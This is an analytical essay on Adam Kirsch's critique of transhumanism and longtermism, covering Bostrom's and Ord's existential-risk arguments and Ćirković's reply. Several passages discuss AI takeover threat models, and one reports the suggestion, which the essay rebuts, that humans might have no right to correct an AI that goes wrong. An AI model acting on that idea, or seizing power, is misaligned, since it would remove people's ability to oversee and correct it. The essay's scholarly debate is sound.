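# Adam Kirsch on Longtermism, Existential Risk and Effective Altruism

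## Kirsch, his book and the thinkers it discusses

Adam Kirsch (born 1976) is an American poet, literary critic and editor. In January 2023 he published *The Revolt Against Humanity: Imagining a Future Without Us*, a book of about a hundred pages on writers who expect human beings to die out or be replaced by something else, and who, in his account, welcome the prospect. Some are radical environmentalists. Others put their hopes in technology, and Kirsch includes Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in this group. Both are philosophers who made their reputations at Oxford with work on the danger of human extinction. They also did much to shape longtermism and effective altruism, two overlapping movements in ethics and philanthropy, so a reader who accepts Kirsch's portrait of the two men may well view the movements the same way.

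Kirsch came to the subject from literature. After an English degree at Harvard, he worked on the literary pages of The New Republic, and he has since written four collections of verse. The Poetry Foundation's profile *Adam Kirsch* describes him as an exacting formalist who often works in meter and rhyme. His prose includes a life of Benjamin Disraeli, a study of the critic Lionel Trilling and a guide to the classics of Jewish literature. He was an editor of The Wall Street Journal's weekend Review section when his book on humanity came out, and The Atlantic hired him from there as a senior editor in October 2025, according to MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Names Adam Kirsch As Senior Editor*. He still writes about technology as a critic would. In *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, Kirsch (2026) argued that AI writing never changes how anyone sees, because people find new ways to use language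 by going back to their experience of reality.

In a 2023 podcast interview with City Journal, Kirsch said, "I'm not a science-tech writer; I'm really a humanist." He explained that he approached the subject through belief, ethics and values, asking what happens to the questions that religion used to answer if people come to think about humanity in this way. "Humanist" can simply mean someone trained in the humanities, but Kirsch also uses it in a stronger sense, for a person who believes that human beings are the source of meaning and value in the world. He thinks humanism in this stronger sense is under attack.

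Kirsch reports what certain people believe and considers what the spread of those beliefs might do. He does not try to settle whether anyone will ever copy a mind into a computer, and it would be unfair to ask that of the book. The first thing to check is whether he reports the beliefs accurately.

### The revolt against humanity

*The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, an extract in The Atlantic that Kirsch adapted from his book, starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault's 1966 prediction that the modern idea of "man" would one day vanish like a face drawn in sand. Kirsch observes that even the most radical thinkers of the last century stopped short of the actual extinction of *Homo sapiens*, because someone has to be there to draw the next face. He finds a scattered group of people who go further, which he considers new. He calls their shared position, the denial that our species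 must continue, the "revolt against humanity".

Kirsch readily admits that these people do not regard themselves as a movement and that many of them want nothing to do with one another. He groups together two schools that disagree about almost everything except that both imagine worlds from which we have disappeared, "and rightfully so." His case does not depend on their forecasts being correct. He points out that failed prophecies have started movements as large as Christianity and Communism, and he puts the revolt in the same category, though not yet on the same scale. He is more interested in the significance of the predictions than in their likelihood, and *A World Beyond Us* (Cooper 2023), a review by a philosopher who has written on misanthropy, suggests that this may be why he largely ignores some major differences between the futures they describe, such as that between the death of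 every human being and the end of industrial civilization. Either can count in the book as the end of humanity's reign.

In *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd summarizes the book's six chapters. The first introduces the two schools. The second covers the threat of climate change, which Kirsch traces as much to respectable aims, such as prosperity and having children, as to greed or hatred. In the third, he doubts that governments will meet even modest climate goals and turns to writers who recommend withdrawal and small acts of stewardship. The fourth covers people who argue outright for extinction, and the fifth and sixth cover believers in technology. Charles Rubin's review *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (The New Atlantis, 2023) gives the title of the last chapter as "The Sphere of Spiritual Warfare". In that chapter, Kirsch considers how humanists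 could reply.

Kirsch calls the first school **Anthropocene antihumanism**, the view that humanity has ruined nature and that humanity's disappearance should be welcome. "Anthropocene" began as a proposed label for a geological epoch in which human activity is the main force shaping the Earth. Scholars in the humanities took it up with more enthusiasm than geologists did, and in 2024 the geologists' international union rejected a proposal to make it an official epoch. Kirsch distinguishes antihumanists from ordinary environmentalists by what each side wants to save. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned against the pesticide DDT, wanted people to use such chemicals without destroying themselves along with the insects, whereas an antihumanist denies that people have any special claim to be here.

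One of his examples is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms the person who does so. His argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. For anyone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If nobody exists, Benatar holds, the absence of pain is still good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because there is nobody to miss it. On this view, a person who never exists avoids pain and loses nothing. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children, and he would welcome human extinction.

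That argument doesn't depend on the state of the planet and would hold even on a pristine Earth, provided the people on it sometimes suffered. When Kirsch described Benatar to City Journal, he gave two reasons to stop reproducing, the unhappiness of human life and the relief to other species, and only the second concerns the Anthropocene. Another of his examples, the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, fits the school imperfectly for the opposite reason. Kingsnorth, a founder of the Dark Mountain group, writes out of grief for nature, but he is most clearly ready to see the end of industrial civilization. Kidd asks Kirsch whether he is talking about the destruction of humankind or of certain forms of life. The first school is therefore looser than its name implies.

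**Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In The American Scholar, where another extract from the book appeared, Kirsch dates it as a distinct school to the 1980s. By the 1990s its adherents had their own publications and two main organizations, the Extropy Institute, now defunct, and the World Transhumanist Association, which took the name Humanity+ in 2008. For a short statement of its aims he goes to the Transhumanist Declaration, which about twenty scientists and writers, Bostrom among them, issued in 1998. As Kirsch quotes it in that extract, The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, the signatories hold that most of humanity's potential is still unrealized, and they hope to overcome aging, the limits of the intellect, involuntary suffering and confinement to one planet. They acknowledge serious risks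 in the new technologies. They also want individuals to have wide personal choice about which of them to use, so the program, on its face, asks nobody to give anything up. (The wording Kirsch quotes is that of a later revision, which Humanity+ adopted in 2009.)

Transhumanists differ on how far such changes would go. Some expect genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines on the scale of molecules, to stretch a human life to centuries. Others think the future belongs to artificial intelligence that never had a body. In either case the result might be a **posthuman**, a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. The more ambitious writers speak of a **cosmic endowment**, all the matter and energy in the reachable universe, seen as a resource for future minds. The best-known popularizer of transhumanism is the American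 inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that he was taking 250 supplements a day in the hope of living until medicine could reverse aging. Bostrom, whom Kirsch calls the leading academic philosopher of transhumanism, supplies most of the philosophy.

### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

People who hope for a vast posthuman future have an obvious reason to fear that humanity will end early. An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity or its descendants could achieve. Bostrom brought the term into use in a 2002 paper. The second part of the definition covers cases in which nobody dies. For example, a world government that permanently halted science might count as an existential catastrophe even if its subjects lived in comfort. This part also depends on a judgment about what is worth achieving, which people who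 fear extinction may not share. The 2009 text of the Transhumanist Declaration makes the same link between transhumanism and existential risk that Kirsch does, listing the reduction of existential risks among its urgent priorities.

**Longtermism** is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, largely because so many people may live then. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years; Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), writes of trillions of years still to come. If a life in a million years counts as much as a life today, nearly everything at stake in human history lies in the future and would be lost if humans went extinct this century. This is longtermists' usual reason for concern about existential risk, but a simpler reason is that extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

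**Effective altruism** is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Ord and a younger Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, helped to found it. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), its first organization was Giving What We Can, which began in 2009 to identify effective charities and ask people to pledge part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers, followed two years later. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, names the same founders and describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism. It lists the movement's early causes as poverty in poor countries and the treatment of animals on factory farms. MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, came out in 2022. Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long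 Run* describes him as one of the leaders in moving effective altruists from global health toward the long-term future.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005, and Ord was a research fellow there when he wrote *The Precipice*. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports that the institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism by 2012, when MacAskill became the centre's president. They also shared some tools, including expected value, which ranks actions by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability. By this measure, one chance in a thousand of saving a million people is equal to saving a thousand people for certain. An effective altruist can use this calculation to choose between two malaria charities. If it includes the unborn generations of the next million years, a small reduction in the chance of extinction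 outweighs almost anything a charity could do for people alive today.

The New Republic also traces both movements to utilitarianism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its results. Many effective altruists would object, including MacAskill, who has argued that the movement leaves room for other moral views. An idea could easily pass from Bostrom to MacAskill through shared offices and a shared method of calculation, but that isn't evidence that donors to a malaria charity want posthuman descendants or have ever thought about them.

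Before the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, Kirsch described it as the world's leading center for transhumanist thought. The institute described itself more broadly, in terms of big-picture questions about humanity and its prospects.

### What Kirsch wrote, and the words he used

Kirsch (2020) first wrote about these matters at the height of the pandemic, in *Looking Forward to the End of Humanity*, an essay for The Wall Street Journal. He suggested that Covid-19 might give transhumanism the push it needed by making everyone's biological fragility so plain. He noted that transhumanists had long worried that nuclear war, an asteroid, a technological accident or a pandemic could wipe everyone out. But he ended with the danger of inequality, with a rich minority living safely behind screens while other people did the physical work.

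The book followed in January 2023, together with the two extracts. The Atlantic's, titled "The End of Us" in print, covers both schools, while The American Scholar's, from January 19, is almost entirely about transhumanism. Kirsch also gave several interviews that winter and spring. He talked to City Journal, a conservative urban policy magazine, and to the historian Richard Aldous for Bookstack's *Adam Kirsch on Imagining Earth without Humans* (2023). Religious hosts evidently saw the subject as relevant to them too. Kirsch talked to the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler for Thinking in Public's *The New Religion of Artificial Intelligence and Its Threat to Human Dignity* (2023), and appeared on the podcast of the Catholic magazine Commonweal, which introduced the episode with his question, "Is the existence of homo sapiens an absolute value?"

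Kirsch told City Journal that he had not set out to answer that question. "I'm not arguing for it, and I'm actually not even arguing against it," he said of the revolt; he wanted to explore the ideas and the people advancing them. In *The Revolt Against Humanity*, a letter to readers, Nicholas Lemann, the director of the publisher's series, likewise presents Kirsch as an observer and expects most readers to finish the book intrigued but skeptical. By his own account, Kirsch withholds a verdict on the central proposal, but he does pass judgment on other points. He thinks transhumanists have "an innate tendency to overpromise," for instance, and notes that Kurzweil's target date for reversing aging has already passed.

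In the same interview, Kirsch named Bostrom as one of the people he engages with most in the book. He described Bostrom as a philosopher who works through scenarios, not as someone who welcomes the end of human life. In Kirsch's account, Bostrom asks how humans might keep an artificial intelligence under control, or which possible endings of human life would be the most and least desirable.

The words "longtermism" and "effective altruism" do not appear in the 2020 essay, the two extracts or the City Journal interview, nor does MacAskill's name. In The Atlantic, Kirsch defines "existential risk" as the danger that we will destroy ourselves "before securing the future of the mind," which makes the transhumanist's hope part of the term's meaning. In The American Scholar the phrase appears only in the subtitle of Ord's book, and in 2020 Kirsch wrote of "existential threats." Kidd, Rubin and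 Cooper mention neither movement in their reviews of the book.

He almost certainly had the opportunity. MacAskill's book had come out the previous August, and in November the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, put the movement on front pages. Other critics did make the connection. The subtitle of Quillette's December 2023 article calls on effective altruists to "rediscover humanism," which is close to what a reader of Kirsch might have told them. But Kirsch was writing about Bostrom and Ord as transhumanists. To use his portrait to criticize longtermism, a critic would have to show that longtermists need the hopes he attributes to those two. A longtermist who wanted only a very long future for *Homo sapiens* would not need them.

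## Why Kirsch treats existential-risk thinkers as transhumanists

Preventing human extinction looks like the opposite of a revolt against humanity, so Kirsch needs an argument to put Bostrom and Ord among the rebels. He never sets it out in steps, but the two extracts from his book supply its parts:

1. Humanity may be the only intelligent species in the universe, so its extinction might put an end to mind everywhere.
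2. People who fear extinction for this reason want to save a potential, and they don't require *Homo sapiens* to be the one that fulfills it.
3. Human minds and bodies are too limited to fulfill it, so posthumans will have to.
4. Concern with existential risk therefore belongs to transhumanism.

Kirsch writes in The Atlantic that if humans go extinct, "it may be game over for the mind." He finds it notable that transhumanists, despite their enthusiasm about space, mostly doubt that we will ever meet another intelligent species, since company in the universe would make humanity's fate matter less. To describe humanity's potential, he quotes Ord, who loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish." In The American Scholar, he writes that human beings could not fulfill that potential themselves, because there is a limit to how much we can feel and how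 deeply we can think, and because bodies that need oxygen, water and food will never reach another galaxy.

All this may explain why transhumanists care about existential risk, but it doesn't follow that everyone who cares about existential risk is a transhumanist. Vegetarians have a reason to object to factory farms, but so do many people who eat meat. Kirsch's conclusion requires the stronger claim that the hope for posthumans is what makes extinction worth preventing.

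### Bostrom's four kinds of catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The definition doesn't mention human beings, which fits Kirsch's reading. Bostrom sorts the risks into four classes, taking some of their names from T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper."

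| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or design | Nuclear war; an engineered virus; a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any human |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but something permanently stops it from developing into posthumanity | A collapse after which too few resources remain to rebuild; a world government that halts technical progress |
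| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable | One mind, copied into a computer and then enhanced, takes over and imposes its own preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization arises, then slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | A race to colonize space favors beings that spend all they have on spreading further |

Kirsch describes only two of Bostrom's categories, bangs and whimpers, and he gets whimpers wrong. He explains them as cases where humanity survives but achieves very little, for instance because it uses up the planet's resources too quickly. But Bostrom classes resource depletion as a crunch, and in his scheme a whimper can't begin until posthumans exist.

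The slip hides some of Kirsch's best evidence. Three of Bostrom's four classes refer to posthumanity, and he cites the Transhumanist FAQ for the word's meaning. One of his crunches is "technological arrest," in which we never reach a posthuman world because the step proves too hard. Someone who didn't want posthumans would have no reason to call that a catastrophe. So in 2002 Bostrom built the hope for posthumans into the idea of existential risk.

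Bostrom worried more about bangs, though. He thought a crunch much less likely and did not want it to dominate anyone's thinking, and a bang would kill everyone, whatever they hoped to become. Some of his proposals would suit a transhumanist, such as developing superintelligence early so that it can help with other dangers. Others are what any cautious government might consider: international agreements, tracking asteroids, and slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. In *Astronomical Waste*, he calculated that every year's delay in colonizing space forfeits an enormous number of happy lives, but still concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed.

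Kirsch says these thinkers want to secure "the future of the mind," but that phrase is a little too broad, because the survival of just any mind would not satisfy Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) allows that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after us, but sees no guarantee that it would have the qualities we value. He also counts it as a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replace us, however clever they are.

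### The cosmic endowment and the figure of 10^85

In Kirsch's account, humanity's function is to turn the cosmic endowment into "computronium," matter arranged to compute. He cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI, for the claim that a computer made from the whole endowment could perform at least 10^85 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2020, Fugaku, performed about 10^17.

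Kirsch has compared a total with a speed. The passage appears in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, and there 10^85 is the number of operations the endowment would allow altogether. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, gives it as a total too. Bostrom reaches it by supposing that spacecraft traveling close to the speed of light could reach about 10^20 stars, and that a civilization could draw about 10^47 operations a second from the energy of each one. That makes 10^67 a second. Stars shine for roughly 10^18 seconds, so the total is 10^85. The right number to set beside Fugaku's is 10^67, and Kirsch's is too high by a factor of a billion billion. (Fugaku still loses badly.)

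Bostrom uses the total to count possible lives. He assumes that running a copy of a human brain takes 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^27 over a hundred-year life, so 10^85 operations would be enough for 10^58 lives. The chapter is about how an artificial intelligence might take over the world, and the calculation shows how much would then depend on its goals. Bostrom imagines each life's happiness as a single teardrop of joy and adds that we had better make sure they really are tears of joy. Elsewhere in the book, he warns that an AI told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with computronium and use it to run minds stripped of memory, perception and language, because pleasure doesn't require them.

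Kirsch calls the arithmetic a gloss on an essentially religious idea. Whether or not it is religious, Bostrom is clearly not thinking only of *Homo sapiens* when he counts 10^58 computer-run lives. But in the same pages of *Superintelligence*, he also estimates about 10^35 lives for biological humans on planets around other stars. Anyone who finds interstellar travel absurd can do the same calculation for Earth alone.

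### An argument that needs only Earth

Bostrom did it himself in the 2013 paper. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, and he assumes that it can support a billion people at a time. With lives of about a hundred years:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8:

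10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

Bostrom calculates that this tiny reduction is worth, on average, a hundred million lives. He assumes here that everyone stays on Earth and that no one's body is technologically altered.

The larger figures in the paper are less consistent. Bostrom estimates that computers across the reachable universe could support 10^54 years of human-like experience, and equates this with 10^71 operations. At his own rate of 10^17 operations a second for each brain, the answer should be around 10^78. He seems not to have multiplied by the number of seconds in a year. Later, he gives the 10^54 figure a one percent chance of being right and calculates that an even smaller reduction in risk is worth 10^20 lives, but his assumptions yield 10^30. Both errors concern minds run on computers, so they don't affect the case for a human future on Earth.

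That case also assumes that people who may never exist count as much as people alive now, that their lives can be added together, and that humanity will last the full billion years if it survives this century's dangers. If every later century instead carried a one-in-six risk, Ord's figure for this one, humanity could expect about five more centuries after this one, or five billion lives at Bostrom's population. The same reduction in this century's risk would then save fifty of those lives.

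So the argument yields its enormous result only if the danger falls and stays very low. A defender of Kirsch could point out that Bostrom expects much of that safety to come from advanced technology. He reasons that once there are colonies in space, no disaster on one planet can kill everyone, and that a superintelligent adviser would foresee dangers. But someone else might hope to achieve the same safety through treaties, better government and careful control of laboratories. The Earth-only calculation requires safety, but it doesn't depend on how that safety is achieved.

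The 2013 paper also moves away from the word "posthumanity." Bostrom makes "technological maturity" the goal instead, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. A mature civilization could redesign human bodies, but Bostrom adds in a note that it need not. The paper still strongly supports Kirsch's reading, because Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species, and writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

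### Ord's reasons and Ord's hopes

Kirsch reports Ord's best-known estimate as a one-in-six chance that humanity will destroy itself in the next hundred years. In *The Precipice*, the figure covers any existential catastrophe, including a collapse from which survivors could never recover. Ord considers artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours the largest risk, with about a one-in-ten chance of causing such a catastrophe, and he puts the chance from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. A reader could accept all these estimates and still hate the idea of living to 170.

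The hopes on the opening page of Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) are mostly familiar ones that a socialist or a Methodist could share. In 80,000 Hours' extract from the book, Ord begins with the hundreds of millions of years for which Earth will remain habitable, which he considers enough "to end disease, poverty and injustice forever." He then turns to space, which would give us more time. In another passage, printed in Root Quarterly's *The Long Reflection* (2020), he adds the suffering of billions of animals in the meat industry to the list of wrongs we can end "if we survive."

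Ord gives several reasons for protecting humanity besides the size of the future. An existential catastrophe would harm people alive today. It would also break faith with earlier generations, who built up languages, arts, sciences and institutions and handed them on. Ord thinks we owe it to them to do the same. He also compares humanity to a single person with a character. A civilization that gambles its future for short-term gain lacks prudence and patience, like an adolescent who risks an entire adult life for a thrill. His last reason is that we may be alone in the universe, and Kirsch picks this one as the starting point for his reconstruction.

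Bostrom also gives arguments that don't depend on arithmetic. In his 2013 paper, he quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases our duty to the future on loyalty to a shared human project. Bostrom also suggests that believers might expect God to be displeased if we smashed His masterpiece.

The New York Review of Books describes Ord's reasons as a mixture of classical utilitarian considerations and ones based on "ideal goods," the philosophical term for things such as knowledge and beauty. Its reviewer complains that Ord doesn't fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to those of us alive now. The review also notes Ord's admission that, when he was younger, he sometimes took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer. That thought is close to Benatar's argument, though Ord has spent much of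 his career on the opposing side.

None of these reasons shows that Ord is not a transhumanist. Kirsch has read the hopes of both men correctly, and the best way to defend his reading is to quote Ord. Ord writes that fulfilling our potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today." He adds that keeping humanity as it is forever might squander most of what it could become. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, a talk for the website Edge, he wants to protect the "seed of humanity" so that we can "grow into something even more amazing."

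Kirsch is less reliable on the part those hopes play. In The American Scholar, he says transhumanists think human nature makes it impossible for us to get past the precipice, and Kidd takes from the book that, for Ord, we need "species transformation" because we can't be trusted with our power. But in Ord's plan, human beings much like us have to get past the precipice first, and their descendants can then decide whether to become something else. According to a review in the Church Times, Ord wants humanity to make itself secure, with the help of international coordination, and then to hold a "Long Reflection" on its future. Settling the galaxy might come centuries later.

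### Longtermists in general

Bostrom and Ord are unusually influential, but they are only two people. The journalist Kelsey Piper gives an insider's account of what other effective altruists think in *What We Owe The Future*, her review of MacAskill's book of the same name. She reports that nearly all of them agree that future people matter. Those who work on clean water or cash transfers usually doubt that anyone can predictably help people in the distant future, so they help people now. Most longtermists, in her account, think the most important task is to prevent extinction, and many spend their lives trying to stop one particular technology from killing everybody within a hundred years. Her examples of useful work are better protective equipment and testing wastewater for new diseases. Her account is a personal impression, not a survey, but it doesn't mention posthumans.

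In 2020, Kirsch illustrated transhumanists' fear of extinction by quoting the science writer Tom Chivers, who thought that humans might last a billion years or longer "if we don't screw it up." Chivers was talking about humans rather than posthumans, and was making the plainer, Earth-only argument.

This view differs from Bostrom's on whether the future can go well if technology stops advancing. Suppose that a billion people at a time live on Earth for the next billion years, safe and content, with bodies and minds like ours, and that their technology permanently levels off not far above today's. On the Earth-only sum, this future is a complete success, because all 10^16 lives are lived. In Bostrom's 2013 classification, it is "permanent stagnation," an existential catastrophe, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. A longtermist who would be happy with that future doesn't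 need to accept transhumanism.

Some longtermists would find it hard to be happy with a future of 10^16 lives. Anyone who thinks that more good lives are always better, and that a mind in a computer could live one, has to compare that number with the 10^52 or more lives that Bostrom thinks computers could support. *Universe's resources*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, starts from a billion more years of life on Earth, but its subject is the whole cosmic endowment. This reasoning leads to a posthuman future through a theory about adding up lives and a guess about what machines can feel, neither of which is part of longtermism itself.

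## Whether replacement by posthumans is the end of humanity

To Kirsch, anyone who hopes for posthumans is looking forward to a world without us. Whether that is fair depends on how the posthumans arrive and what happens to everybody else when they do. There are at least four possibilities:

| Outcome | People alive at the time | *Homo sapiens* afterwards | Minds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successor | Die in a disaster, or grow old without children | None | Animals at most |
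| Gradual transformation | Live on, while later generations alter themselves | Dwindles to none | Posthumans descended from us |
| Coexistence | Live on, and have ordinary human descendants | Survives | Humans alongside posthumans or AI |
| Violent replacement | Die at the hands of machines | None | AI |

Kirsch writes in The Atlantic that both camps imagine "worlds from which we have disappeared," a phrase that fits every row of the table except coexistence. He also describes a grim form of coexistence, in which the superior machines that some transhumanists await would reduce us to the rank we now give animals, if they didn't wipe us out. Humans would still exist in that world, so it fits only his looser phrase, "the end of humanity's reign on Earth."

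Kirsch distinguishes replacement by posthumans from extinction. In The American Scholar, he says that transhumanists expect us to disappear "by climbing instead of falling," and that our successors would preserve what is best about us. He groups the two outcomes together because he asks of both whether the future has to contain *Homo sapiens*.

It is reasonable to ask whether any humans would remain, but the answer leaves out most of what people dread about extinction. If someone's great-grandchildren chose to live to 300, and their descendants chose stranger things, the species might eventually be gone without anyone dying early or giving up a life they wanted to keep. A machine that killed everyone would also leave no humans, but it would cut short the lives of people who wanted to go on living.

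Cooper thinks Kirsch passes over some differences, including the one between a world of cyborgs and a world of disembodied artificial intelligences. A cyborg is somebody's child, or the same person with new parts, while an AI might have no such tie to anyone.

### What the two camps have in common

Kirsch told Templeton Ideas, the John Templeton Foundation's magazine, that antihumanists and transhumanists both arrive at the view that "there's nothing essential about the existence of Homo sapiens." He also grants a large difference between them. Antihumanists think the universe can be meaningful with no consciousness in it, whereas transhumanists think it would be meaningless without minds, though not necessarily human ones, to experience and understand it.

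Good evidence supports the likeness. The transhumanist Max More, whom Kirsch quotes in The American Scholar, wrote that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance." Benatar, a philosopher who thinks people should stop having children, attributes worry about a world without humans to arrogance or sentimentality. Some AI enthusiasts make the same accusation. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on a website opposed to building superhuman AI, quotes one who imagines that the machines "kill us all" and asks whether that would be so bad. He finds it arrogant to think that our form should last forever.

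But the shared premise is weaker than Kirsch's conclusion. He says we have disappeared from both futures "and rightfully so," which doesn't follow from our being inessential. A French poet can accept that poetry would survive without French and still be appalled that French might die out. Benatar gets from "inessential" to "rightly gone" by adding a claim about suffering. A transhumanist would have to add something else, perhaps that posthumans will be better than we are and that there won't be room for both.

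Cooper finds another difference between the camps. Antihumanists think humanity is morally awful, while transhumanists need only think it immature. Transhumanists can hardly think much worse of it, because nobody could look forward to successors designed by people as greedy and short-sighted as antihumanists believe we are.

The two camps might also disagree about policy more than Kirsch expects. He told Templeton Ideas that he could imagine both preferring a world of 70 million people to one of seven billion. A longtermist who adds up future lives would have trouble agreeing. In Bostrom's Earth-only calculation, reducing the population from a billion to 70 million would cut the number of future lives by about 93 percent, unless the smaller world lasted much longer.

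### Why should human goals prevail?

Kirsch writes in The Atlantic that artificial intelligence makes the issue harder, because people now have to explain why their own goals should win out over a machine's. Anyone living when the machines took power would fare badly, he grants, but a world run by nonhuman minds might contain less cruelty and waste, and those minds might appreciate creation more than we do. He also wonders whether our preferences matter at all. Perhaps, like God after giving humanity free will, we would have no right to intervene when the AI we made goes wrong.

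Anyone who thinks cruelty is bad has to admit that a kinder species is possible, but an AI able to seize power would not necessarily be kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. He compares a world of clever machines without consciousness to a Disneyland without children. Such a world would be free of cruelty, but only because nothing in it would be conscious.

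This argument is also circular. "Less cruelty and waste" is a human standard, so if the machines' world is better by that standard, some of our goals have prevailed after all. The comparison with God has a similar weakness, because people who build a machine and can still correct it haven't forfeited anything yet.

### Ćirković's reply

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, has written the fullest reply to Kirsch from the transhumanist side. In *The penalty of Adams*, which the Journal of Posthuman Studies accepted in March, Ćirković (2026) treats Kirsch as a sincere investigator who has made a serious mistake. He is much ruder about the other Adam of the title, the science journalist Adam Becker. He thinks Kirsch is wrong to see antihumanism and transhumanism as symmetrical. He pictures a triangle in which transhumanism is close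 to Kirsch's humanism and antihumanism is far from both.

His main argument comes from biology. He points out that new forms of life don't need to eliminate old ones. Microbes that live without oxygen survived the arrival of microbes that use it. Bacteria didn't die out when more complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. So a world with posthumans could still have plenty of ordinary people.

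This refutes the idea that replacement is a law of evolution, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because the examples are all survivors. Every other species of human is extinct, and Kirsch said in a WhoWhatWhy podcast interview, *Would the World Be Better Off Without Us?*, that people were exterminating whole species with fire and herding 10,000 years ago. He told City Journal that human preferences and activities now determine which species thrive. Chickens have done extremely well, measured by population. Coexistence with a much more powerful species depends on what that species wants, and we can't infer what a superintelligence would want from the history of bacteria.

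Ćirković calls the idea that AI will exterminate us "unsupported nonsense." He cites as an example *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares, two longtime researchers on AI risk, warn that superhuman AI will end humanity unless the companies racing to build it change course. Their argument doesn't assume that evolution is a ladder. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful machines don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky accepts that slight concern for us would be enough for an AI to leave us alive, but he thinks that instilling slight concern is about as hard as instilling full concern. One may doubt that, but to answer it Ćirković would need an argument about how engineers shape a machine's goals, and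 his argument is about lizards and birds.

His second point is that our values could outlast our bodies. A world with nobody of our physical type in it "needs by no means be the world without our values." That seems truer of some values than of others. A being made of silicon could presumably love truth or hate injustice, but it is less clear that it could enjoy a meal, or have courage if it couldn't die. Cooper thinks our thoughts, moods and feelings are unimaginable without a body that acts in the world, and he faults Kirsch for accepting too quickly that a mind is a system for processing information. If Cooper is right, an uploaded mind might use our words for values without sharing the values themselves.

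Ćirković also argues that extinction differs in kind from transhumanism because it prevents any further choices, while transhumanism leaves people free to change their minds. This is his best argument, and it seems decisive against antihumanists who want literal extinction. It also works for gradual, voluntary transformation, at least until the changes become irreversible. But it doesn't cover every posthuman future. Someone killed by a machine has no choices left, and in one of Bostrom's own catastrophes a single enhanced mind takes over and imposes its preferences on everyone.

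Finally, Ćirković criticizes Kirsch's humanism, which he considers an unstable middle position. He asks whether humanists would have to ban advanced AI or the settlement of space, and what a liberal society that refused to improve human morals by technology would do about a fanatic with a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks humanists can keep humanity as it is only by denying future people a say in what they become, and that they must eventually choose between antihumanism and transhumanism.

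Kirsch partly agrees. He told WhoWhatWhy that his views had moved "slightly in the direction of resignation," because objections like his had never stopped technology. Both men may be too quick to give up on a middle course. In The American Scholar, Kirsch describes the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court sent him to prison for three years. The ban may not last, but a society can renew a limit every generation without believing that human nature is fixed. A posthuman society would also face the fanatic, who would probably have better weapons.

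### Fifty years to live

Ćirković thinks Kirsch in fact agrees with him on something more basic. Kirsch writes in the book that if we knew our species would disappear in, say, fifty years, "all the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd." Ćirković calls this a rough, intuitive version of longtermism.

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler had worked out a similar thought at length in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By the "afterlife" he means other people going on living after we die. He asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early at all. People simply become infertile, and the human race grows old and ends. (Kirsch uses the film of the same story in The Atlantic to show a society breaking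 down as extinction approaches.)

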